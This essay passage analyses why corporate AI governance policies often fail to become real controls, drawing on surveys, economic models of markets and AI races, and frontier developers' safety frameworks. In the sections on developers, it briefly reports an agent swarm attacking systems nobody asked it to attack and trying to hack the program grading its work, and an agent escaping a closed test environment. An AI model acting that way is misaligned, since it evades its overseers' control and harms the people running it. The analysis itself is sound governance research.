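| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 96% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 85% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 84% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 81% |
| Organizational reputation | 37% | 29% | 78% |
| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% | 78% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 73% |
| Workforce displacement | 16% | 11% | 69% |
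| Resource misuse | 27% | 18% | 67% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 66% |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 64% |
| National security | 12% | 6% | 50% |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% | 43% |

(The table omits physical safety and political stability, which fewer than 40 organizations each called relevant. The ratio only approximates the share of worried organizations that act.)

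The pattern broadly fits the theory. The combined ratio is 87% for inaccuracy, cybersecurity, compliance and reputation, the risks that most directly cost the firm money, and about 63% for fairness, workforce displacement, national security and environmental impact, where the harm falls mostly on others. In percentage points, the gap is wider for unintended actions (15) and explainability (13) than for intellectual property and privacy, where McKinsey calls it especially pronounced. In relative terms, it is widest for environmental impact.

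A data leak mostly hurts the people whose data it exposes, but privacy law makes firms answer for some of that harm. This may be part of why firms mitigate privacy risks. Sixty percent of the organizations said that the EU's data protection regulation, GDPR, influenced their decisions about responsible AI.

Another possible explanation is that firms mitigate the risks they know how to mitigate. They can reduce inaccuracy by having someone check the output. Reducing a chatbot's environmental impact is harder for a firm that uses someone else's data center and may not know how much electricity the chatbot uses. This explanation fits the figure for unintended actions better than the externality theory does. An AI agent that deletes files or sends a wrong payment hurts the firm that runs it, so self-interest should produce a high ratio, but the ratio is only 66%. Explainability is similar, because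 a firm that cannot explain its own system's decisions has trouble fixing them.

Fairness fits the externality theory poorly for another reason. A year earlier, 34% of organizations considered it relevant and 29% were mitigating it, a ratio of 85%. That was higher than the ratios for cybersecurity (80%) and reputation (69%). The people harmed by unfair AI were outsiders in both years, so something else must have caused the high ratio and the later fall to 73%. The cause could be changing legal or political pressure, or a different sample of organizations.

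The ratios may also understate the effect of harm that falls on outsiders. A manager who thinks only of the company's own losses might not call environmental impact a relevant risk at all, and 86% of the organizations didn't. Such neglect lowers the first column of the table but doesn't show up in the ratio.

In a newer McKinsey survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,719 people in May and June and identified 92 whose organizations got the most financial benefit from AI. These organizations were much more likely than the rest to be working to mitigate unauthorized or unintended actions, and more than three times as likely to be using AI agents at scale in most business functions. Firms evidently can work on this risk when they have enough at stake, so its difficulty doesn't always stop them. But these firms probably also have more skilled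 staff, which makes the same work easier for them.

A better test would hold the difficulty of checking constant and vary who is harmed by a mistake. The bank's AI assistant could draft letters offering credit and letters refusing it. A mistake in an offer tends to cost the bank money, while a mistake in a refusal mostly hurts the applicant. Both kinds of letter are about equally easy to check, so if officers spent four seconds on refusals and four minutes on offers, difficulty would be a poor explanation for the difference.

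## Why written policies often fail to become working controls

A bank that wants an AI assistant with good controls could buy one if a supplier offered it. Whether suppliers do depends on whether a careful supplier can charge more than a careless one.

### Two suppliers the bank cannot tell apart

Akerlof's used-car argument in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) also applies to AI. Suppose two suppliers each offer the invented bank an assistant that would save it $200,000 a year if nothing went wrong. One supplier tests every update and limits which files the assistant can open, while the other does neither.

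| | Careful supplier | Careless supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of supplying the assistant | $155,000 | $100,000 |
| Bank's expected loss from failures | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Most the bank would pay if it knew which was which | $180,000 | $120,000 |
| Gain for the bank and supplier to share | $25,000 | $20,000 |

The careful supplier offers the better deal. But a bank that thinks it is equally likely to get either product will pay at most $150,000. That is less than the careful supplier's costs, so the supplier has to leave the market or drop its controls. Once the bank realizes this, it will pay no more than $120,000.

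Unlike owners of used cars, AI suppliers choose how good their product is. Suppose the controls added only $30,000 to the supplier's costs instead of $55,000. The careful supplier could then sell at $150,000 and make $20,000. But it could make $50,000 by quietly dropping the controls, and the bank might not notice for years.

Akerlof suggested several remedies, including guarantees. A promise to repay the bank's losses would cost the careful supplier $20,000 a year and the careless one $80,000, bringing their total costs to $175,000 and $180,000. The careful supplier could then undercut its rival. This works only if the bank can prove that the assistant caused a loss and the supplier can afford to pay. A guarantee also gives the bank's own officers less reason to read the letters.

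### When a certificate attracts the wrong suppliers

A certificate seems simpler than a guarantee. Suppose an auditor charges $10,000, and banks will pay the full $180,000 for a certified assistant. The careful supplier cannot sell without a certificate, so it makes $15,000 a year with one and nothing otherwise. The careless supplier makes $20,000 uncertified and $70,000 if it can get a certificate. It gains $50,000 from the certificate, over three times as much as the careful supplier.

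If failing the audit costs only the fee, the careless supplier will apply unless the auditor catches more than five in six careless applicants. If the auditor catches none, both suppliers get certificates, banks can't use the certificates to tell them apart, and the price returns to $150,000.

Edelman's study of website seals, *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found this problem in a real market. The figures Anderson and Moore quote from it imply that a malicious site was about 2.8 times as likely as an honest one to carry the large vendor's seal. But Edelman found that sites with the Better Business Bureau's seal, which was harder to get, were slightly more trustworthy than other sites.

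ISO/IEC 42001 certification has some features of a stricter seal. An independent body audits the organization, returns for yearly checks, and can withdraw the certificate. But the organization pays its auditor, as vendors did under the Common Criteria, and chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. The auditor also certifies a management system rather than a product, so a supplier could have an orderly procedure for recording errors and still sell an assistant that makes many.

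Research on pollution suggests that outside audits help even when the audited firm pays for them. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary program, improved their environmental performance more slowly than other firms did. No outsider checked the members at the time. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash found that US facilities certified under ISO 14001, an environmental standard with outside audits, complied better with clean air law than they would have without certification. The two programs differed in other ways, so the audits may not explain the whole difference.

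Nobody seems to have compared AI failures at firms with and without ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, as Edelman did for websites. Stanford HAI reports that 36% of organizations said the standard influenced their responsible-AI decisions, slightly more than the 33% that named NIST's framework. But a firm can borrow ideas from a standard without being audited, so these figures don't show how many organizations are certified. For now, a buyer should treat the certificate as modest evidence of care and ask what it covers.

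### Policies adopted for outsiders

Directors can have as much trouble seeing what happens in their own offices as a buyer has in judging a supplier. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organizations adopt the formal procedures outsiders consider proper because looking proper brings money, support and protection from criticism. These procedures often get in the way of the work. To avoid giving up either, an organization keeps the procedure on paper and lets people work much as before, which is called decoupling.

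Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan describe managers who avoid close inspection and assume in good faith that everyone is doing their job. The bank's 50,000 AI-drafted letters a year come to 200 per working day, and spending five minutes reading each one would take almost 17 hours. If one loan officer has to review them alongside other work, the four-second approvals are almost inevitable. Directors who never open the log can still sincerely believe that a person reviews every letter.

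Later researchers found decoupling where outsiders could have noticed it. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied large American companies that announced they would buy back their own shares. Investors tend to welcome such announcements, but many companies did not follow through, more often where the chief executive had more power over the board.

AI policies meet the conditions for decoupling fairly well. Firms are under pressure to have a policy because customers, regulators and survey researchers ask about it, but few outsiders check what happens afterwards. The rules also slow work that the firm cares about. According to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026), 96% of respondents to a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least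 one AI initiative. That figure includes respondents who saw only one initiative affected, and an effective review process would probably slow some projects.

Surveys that separate writing rules from applying them find a large gap. PPC Land's *Most companies run GenAI almost none can control it report finds* describes another OneTrust survey, conducted with the media company ISMG. In that survey, 15% of organizations had a central governance framework in full operation, and 40% had one that they did not apply systematically. So only about 27% of the organizations with a central framework said it was fully working. PPC Land goes too far in concluding that 85% of organizations cannot verify their controls. That figure includes the 30% whose business units make their own rules, and some of those units may check their controls carefully.

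Similarly, in *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report* by the automation company Zapier, 75% of practitioners agreed that their organization had clearly documented its expectations for AI, and 69% agreed that those expectations were hard to turn into concrete decisions. At least 44% therefore agreed with both. Decoupling could explain this, but so could organizations taking their policies seriously but writing them badly.

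The best-known figures come from the September 2026 survey by EY (2026), in which 98% of companies had an AI policy. According to an adviser's summary of the results, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), 47% said their organization had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) gives the same figure. The 47% may refer to all the companies or only to the 91% that were testing or using AI agents. Either way, at least 40% of the companies had both an AI policy and a known case of bypassing governance.

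The 47% covers everything from a single bypass in several years to a policy that nobody follows. It could also be too low, since executives can report only the bypasses they have heard about. This applies even more to the 26% who told EY that they could not detect unauthorized AI agents in their systems. Some of the other 74% may overestimate their ability to detect them.

### Who gains from speed and who answers for risk

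Meyer and Rowan treat the organization more or less as a single unit that wants to look good. Organizations also skip controls because the people inside them want different things.

Suppose a sales manager at the bank will get a $20,000 bonus if the AI assistant launches by June. A review would delay the launch by three weeks, costing the manager the bonus and the bank $60,000 in lost savings. If the review would prevent $100,000 in expected losses, the bank should do it, but the manager would still prefer to skip it. If it would prevent only $20,000, the bank should skip it, but the risk officer will still want it because the officer would be blamed for a failure and gets no credit for the savings. Some of the bypassing that EY found may therefore have been good for the company, although managers whose bonuses depend on a launch are poor judges of when to skip a review.

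EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) covers 500 leaders at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. 85% said their company put speed to market first and managed the risks as the technology developed, while only 15% said it put "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment" first. Because the second option was so strict, leaders of reasonably careful companies could have chosen the first.

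*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue. Of those surveyed, 45% ranked strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, while 26% named deploying AI as quickly as possible. Yet 87% also said that AI projects needed faster authorization, and 91% of that group wanted approval, monitoring and control to be more effective. It is reasonable to want both faster and more effective reviews, because a slow review can also be a poor one.

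Who can stop a project matters more than anyone's general attitude. In EY's survey of technology companies, 50% said that the people in charge of AI governance or ethics could halt a high-priority or revenue-generating project on their own if it failed the company's safety standards. Another 42% said those people needed the board or chief executive to step in. A risk officer who has to ask for that intervention will probably do so only in serious cases, and launching three weeks too early won't seem serious until something goes wrong.

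Boards may approve AI spending without having thought about governance. The consulting firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior business leaders in February and March 2026. *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (Axios, 2026) reports that 75% of boards had approved major AI investments and 48% had not set expectations for AI governance. At least 23% had therefore approved major investments without setting governance expectations. Grant Thornton's Tom Puthiyamadam blamed competitive "FOMO", the fear of missing out.

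Sometimes nobody knows whose job it is to object. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 37% said AI had made it unclear who owned a decision. Oriserve's *McKinsey's 2026 AI Trust Survey Discovery*, a software vendor's summary, reports that organizations with a function clearly accountable for responsible AI scored an average of 2.6 on McKinsey's four-point scale, compared with 1.8 for those without. If the lower score comes from the 5% of organizations where no function had primary responsibility, it is based on only about 25 organizations. Organizations that take AI seriously are also more likely to assign this responsibility, so assigning it may not have caused the higher score.

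### Shadow AI

Employees can also get around a policy without any manager deciding to bypass it. A clerk who finds the bank's approved assistant too slow can open a chatbot on a personal account and paste in a loan file. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) distinguishes this from other shadow AI because the account belongs to the employee. The bank cannot see what the clerk typed, control how long the supplier keeps it, or close the account.

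Bello and Hastings reviewed 24 studies and six framework documents. They conclude that employees turn to personal tools when the approved ones are slow, unavailable or wrong for the task, and that banning tools without providing a usable alternative tends to make people hide what they are doing. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company, who understood the security risk, likewise told Vanson Bourne's researchers: "blocking access doesn't work. I do upload our business and company information".

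Bello and Hastings also built a model in which a ban leaves a company with almost as much risk as doing nothing. This result comes from the model's assumption that an unenforced ban does nothing, when in practice some employees would obey it. The formula reduces the gap in protection by 90% multiplied by the share of seven technical controls that the company uses, so a company with three of the seven closes about 39% of the gap. Bello and Hastings define the ban as a policy with no technical controls, so the formula gives it no reduction. They say that the model shows the direction of effects rather than their measured size.

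The survey figures on shadow AI are high but rough. In EY's survey of technology companies, 45% reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past year from employees using unauthorized AI tools. Each company had at least 5,000 employees, and a single suspected leak was enough for it to answer "yes".

The same executives said that 52% of departmental AI initiatives lacked formal approval or oversight, although 70% of the executives said their company managed AI approvals centrally. If every company had the same number of initiatives, then even if all of those at the other 30% of companies lacked approval or oversight, so would about 31% of those at the centralized companies. A central approval process evidently doesn't guarantee that departments will use it.

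AI agents make the problem harder because employees can now build their own tools as well as use existing ones. EY (2025) found that two-thirds of companies let employees develop or deploy their own AI agents in some form. Of those companies, 60% had formal, organization-wide policies to keep such agents in line with their responsible-AI principles. About a quarter of all the companies therefore allowed employee-built agents without such a policy. An agent may keep running after the employee who built it changes departments, which is presumably one reason companies have trouble detecting these agents.

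### Whether the problem is knowledge

Organizations in the AI Index most often cited a lack of knowledge as an obstacle, ahead of budgets and regulatory uncertainty (41%). Few cited a lack of executive support, which counts against the idea that leaders adopt policies just for show. But some respondents were presumably executives, who would be unlikely to name themselves as the obstacle.

There is some direct evidence that executives lack knowledge of AI controls. In its 2025 survey, EY asked senior executives to identify the right controls for five AI risks, and on average only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers did no better, at 11%. EY decided which answers were right, so the exact figure is somewhat suspect. Even so, an executive who cannot tell which control addresses which risk will have trouble noticing that a control is missing.

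Oriserve reports that complaints about knowledge gaps rose from 51% to 59% in a year as policies spread. Firms may have discovered these gaps only when they tried to put a policy into practice, in which case the rise is a sign of progress.

### A stress test of the NIST framework

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, investigated what goes wrong when people do understand the guidance. They gave NIST's framework to the language model GPT-5.5 and had it play four roles at a consumer lender: an enterprise executive, a line executive, a middle manager, and the "system owner", who looks after the AI system day to day.

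Each character faced three problems: a weakly justified decision against a borrower, signs that lending differed for a protected group, and staff who had come to rely too much on the AI. The lender used either a conventional model that scores each loan's risk or an AI assistant that helps staff assess applications. Five runs of each combination produced 120 responses, which a language model scored.

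All 120 responses got full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into suitable local tasks, and identifying who was responsible for what. The responses were weaker at getting the work to someone with the power to act on it and getting a decision back. The table shows how many of the 30 responses in each role got full marks for that link to authority, and how many produced what Simons and Broniatowski call governance value, meaning the work improved the lender's ability to see, decide or correct something.

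| Simulated role | Linked to authority | Governance value |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise executive | 30 | 30 |
| Line executive | 19 | 18 |
| Middle manager | 6 | 6 |
| System owner | 3 | 3 |

The people closest to the AI are likely to notice a problem first, but they are the least able to stop or change the system. A system owner might record for months that loan officers accept whatever the AI assistant suggests. Unless someone acts on that record by changing how the officers work, the problem will continue.

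The kind of AI mattered too. The framework fully fitted the scoring model in all 60 responses but the assistant in only 33. A scoring model has thresholds that the lender can adjust and error rates that it can monitor. The assistant's risks depend on how staff use it, which is harder to measure and correct. Responses about the two systems produced governance value about equally often (27 and 30 times), but they plausibly reduced risk 17 times for the scoring model and only five times for the assistant. None of the 20 responses plausibly reduced risk when staff had drifted into relying on the assistant.

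These results are better evidence about GPT-5.5 than about managers. A real middle manager is busy, may not have read the framework, and might be afraid of annoying the boss. Simons and Broniatowski point out that their characters knew unusually well who did what, so the real difficulties could be worse, though they could also be milder because a real system owner might know which executive to call. Running the same model five times is closer to asking one person the same question five times than to asking five lenders, so we can't use the study's very small p-values to judge how confident to be about real firms.

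The scoring also partly determines the result, because a response could not count as strong overall unless it scored well on the link to authority, and Simons and Broniatowski chose roles that differ mainly in authority. Still, a system owner could earn full marks by describing a workable route to someone who could act, and three of the 30 did. The study is best read as a careful argument, with examples, for why a firm could understand NIST's framework perfectly and still get little from it. Simons and Broniatowski call for a test with real teams.

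### When symbolic policies become real

A policy adopted for show may later become a working control. An employee can cite it when objecting to a launch, and a customer can ask to see a log it mentions. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik describes a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formal budgeting method largely for appearances. The agency had to hire people to run the method, and they believed in it. As they gained influence relative to the old officials, the agency began to use the method in its actual budgeting.

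The same thing could happen with AI. Stanford HAI reports that AI-specific governance roles grew by 17% in 2025. The careers of people in those roles depend on the work having a real effect. But one agency is weak evidence, and a new governance team that can't halt a project could spend years producing only documents.

Making someone responsible seems to matter in other fields. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) studied 708 American workplaces that had tried to increase the diversity of their managers. Making particular people or committees responsible worked better than training managers to be less biased, and training worked better in workplaces that had also assigned responsibility. If AI governance is similar, more training, the popular remedy for the knowledge gap, will achieve less than firms hope if they haven't first decided who is in charge.

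*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) provides the most relevant evidence on inspection. It followed US industrial facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had promised to police themselves. Those facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records, where self-regulation was most needed, were less likely to keep it. Regulators do not yet regularly inspect most firms that use AI, although insurers could do some of the inspecting.

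The evidence on AI itself comes only from surveys. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (December 2026) describes a poll of 1,754 business and government leaders by EY and Oxford Economics. Only 6% said they could monitor most or all of their AI agents, detect problems and recover from them, while 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions. At least 35% therefore let agents make or approve such decisions without reporting that they had all of these controls.

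Among organizations whose agents had attempted a wrong action, 77% of those with full controls said they had stopped every one from taking effect, compared with 62% of the rest. Leaders who say their controls are complete are probably also inclined to say they work, so the true difference could be smaller. The organizations with full controls were also more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval (54% against 33%). This fits Choi's model, in which better controls make wider use of AI worthwhile, and it gives people who want to adopt AI quickly a reason to want controls too.

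Internal checks also seem to have practical effects. In EY's September survey, 92% of the organizations that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and according to Neely the reviews changed decisions about deployment. Firms may send their most doubtful projects for review, and some of the problems were surely small, but a purely ceremonial review would find nothing. Because a review can uncover problems and change deployment decisions, a manager with a deadline has a strong reason not to ask for one.

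## AI developers' warnings and their own safety policies

The companies that build the most capable AI models describe AI's risks in far stronger terms than most of their customers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the developer Anthropic, discussed an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. OpenAI's leaders wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

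If these companies' controls fall short, ignorance and indifference are poor explanations. That makes them a good test of the explanations based on incentives.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

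A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", but it is also how much more a team gets if it wins than if a rival does, provided the winner's AI works. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But with n teams it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the cost balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives:

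s = µ/(en)

(If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.) Doubling either the number of teams or the prize therefore halves the safety level. The table shows the risk of disaster when µ is 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
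| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowing more about capabilities increases the risk of disaster because it shows teams when skipping precautions would benefit them. A team that knows only its own capability, x, takes a share s = x/(en − e + 1) of the possible precautions, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. If everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, because the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With a lead of 0.1 and an e of 1, it takes only a tenth of the possible precautions and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

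Which kind of knowledge creates more risk depends on the model's other parameters. When skill matters more (µ = 4) and two teams compete with e = 1, the risk is 8% if each team knows only its own capability and 23% if both teams know both capabilities.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a race with one finish line and one winner, whereas several companies now sell AI systems of similar quality. It also leaves out regulators and customers, and it covers only information about rivals' capability. Information about rivals' precautions can have the opposite effect.

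### When a pledge to be cautious is worth keeping

In a hypothetical example, two equally able developers compete for a prize of $100 billion. If both are cautious or both race, each has an even chance of winning. A developer that races against a cautious rival wins 90% of the time. A cautious winner never causes a disaster, but a racing winner causes one 20% of the time. A disaster destroys the prize and costs each developer an additional sum. The table shows one developer's expected payoff, in billions of dollars, for two values of that additional loss.

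| Cost of a disaster to each developer | Developer's choice | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Be cautious | 50 | 1 |
| $50 billion | Race | 63 | 30 |
| $300 billion | Be cautious | 50 | −44 |
| $300 billion | Race | 18 | −20 |

If a disaster would cost each developer $50 billion, each gets more by racing, whether or not its rival races. Both therefore race and get $30 billion each, although each would get $50 billion if both were cautious. The two firms with connected AI systems were in the same position when controls were expensive. A voluntary pledge to be cautious would not change this unless breaking it were costly. A penalty above $13 billion would make the pledge worth keeping if the rival also kept it, and a penalty above $29 billion would make it worth keeping even if the rival broke it.

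Repeated races could create that penalty. A developer that broke the pledge would gain $13 billion once and then lose $20 billion in every later round of mutual racing, provided its rival could detect the breach. But if the first winner takes everything, there are no later rounds in which to impose the penalty.

If a disaster would cost each developer $300 billion, each does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is cautious or races. A developer should be cautious if it thinks there is at least a 43% chance that its rival will be. In this case, a pledge can work without a penalty for breaking it, but each developer needs some way to check on the other.

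The two games differ only in how much the developer would lose in a disaster, so enough fear can turn the first into the second, provided the fear affects the developer's decision. A developer that thinks only of its shareholders is more likely to be playing the first game, because their losses are limited. Leaders who also consider the harm to everyone else are more likely to be playing the second.

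### What the developers' safety frameworks promise

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which explain how a developer will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Twelve did so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six other companies from the group that had not published one.

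Stelling and colleagues of the research group SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and risk governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 50% for moderate detail with important gaps. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

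The median score was 18% overall and 20% for risk governance, where scores ranged from 7% (Cohere) to 49% (Anthropic). Only G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, described a formal committee of managers responsible for AI risk. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on internal audit, and Microsoft's scored highest at 50%.

The frameworks did much better on rules for deciding whether to develop or release a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. So most developers had written a policy on releasing models but said little about who inside the company would make sure people followed it.

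A developer that copied the best governance provision from each of its peers would score 75% on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the low governance scores may therefore reflect a failure to adopt known practices, such as the risk committees and internal auditors that banks have long had. The equivalent score for risk analysis is only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well for AI.

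These scores measure documents, so they can misrepresent what companies do. A developer may have good controls that it hasn't described, or may break its promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised in its framework. A promise to hire an outside auditor also earns points even if the auditor is incompetent.

The ranking is less reliable than the general pattern. Meta scored 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers research and other evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42's score is too high.

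Some developers have weakened their frameworks. In August 2025 xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause even if rivals continued, although it explained its reasons at length. That kind of promise is the hardest to keep in the $50 billion game. Anthropic's 49% is for the earlier version of its framework.

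Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI have since slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are better evidence of concern than any statement, because they set the companies back. But outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts of why they slowed down and how much it set them back.

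### Limits on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers limit how capable their models become, using perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text before it is trained to be an assistant. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

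OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to any that exceeded it. Without those details, the proposal is a voluntary pledge, and it would fail in the $50 billion game.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, which perplexity doesn't measure.

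Other research supports part of that objection. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how a model can become more capable without being changed itself, for instance if it gets more computing time per answer or better software tools. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that, at a fixed perplexity, models with downloadable weights improved about half as fast as the best of them did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading developers, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because developers would put more effort into methods the cap doesn't restrict.

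Publishing the figures also carries a risk. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki accepting that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In the race model, such information can make a close race more dangerous. But the model doesn't include agreements, and developers can hardly agree on a limit without a common measure.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

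Embedded evaluators could provide information about a developer's precautions. They are outsiders who have access similar to an employee's and check whether the developer follows its own safety rules. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given this access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, each with an agreed scope. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. These arrangements are a real change, since all twelve frameworks had scored 0% on letting outsiders report their findings without interference.

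Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists what such evaluators could monitor: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Rivals could use this information to learn whether Anthropic was keeping a promise to slow down. But in the $300 billion game, a developer needs to know what every serious rival is doing, and evaluators at two companies can't provide that information about the others.

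### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The commitments are voluntary and, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, include internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by the board. Those are areas in which the signatories' frameworks had been weak:

| Signatory | Risk governance | Committee of managers for risk | Internal audit |
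|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 0% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| SpaceX (xAI's framework) | 16% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 25% | 0% |
| Google (Google DeepMind's framework) | 12% | 0% | 10% |

Reuters reported in December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors would check against, are not due until a month later, on January 31, 2027. A developer that hires its own auditor also has the same reason to pick a lenient one that vendors had under the Common Criteria.

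Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary may prove too harsh, because Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. Unless that happens, a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure.

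### Would leaving the race help?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers who think AI is dangerous still have reason to build it, because stopping would forgo great benefits and let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and because a careful company at the frontier can make the whole industry safer. For example, Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

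In the race model, everyone is usually safer when a team leaves. If no team's capability is known and both e and µ equal 1, going from three teams to two cuts the risk from 67% to 50%. But the teams in the model are all alike, and the developers' argument depends on them being more careful than their competitors.

Suppose three developers are equally likely to win, and the risk of disaster is 10% if the careful one wins and 40% if either of the others does. The overall risk is 30%, and it would rise to 40% if the careful developer dropped out. Staying in keeps the overall risk lower unless the added competition makes the other two so hasty that their risk rises above 55%. If the careful developer's example instead brought their risk down to 30%, the overall risk would fall to about 23%.

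Nobody knows whether a careful developer that stays ahead does more to spread good practices or to speed up the field. Amodei admits that being ahead does speed it up. OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators about a month after Anthropic did. It seems to have followed Anthropic's example, but the accord and the September escape gave it other reasons. Any developer can claim to be the careful one, and outsiders have trouble checking that claim.

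Fear of rivals can make the race more dangerous. A developer that considers an authoritarian state's victory almost as bad as a disaster has an e close to 1, the value at which teams in the model take the fewest precautions. Amodei proposes coordinating with China on safety, which would help if it lowered the stakes or let each side check on the other.

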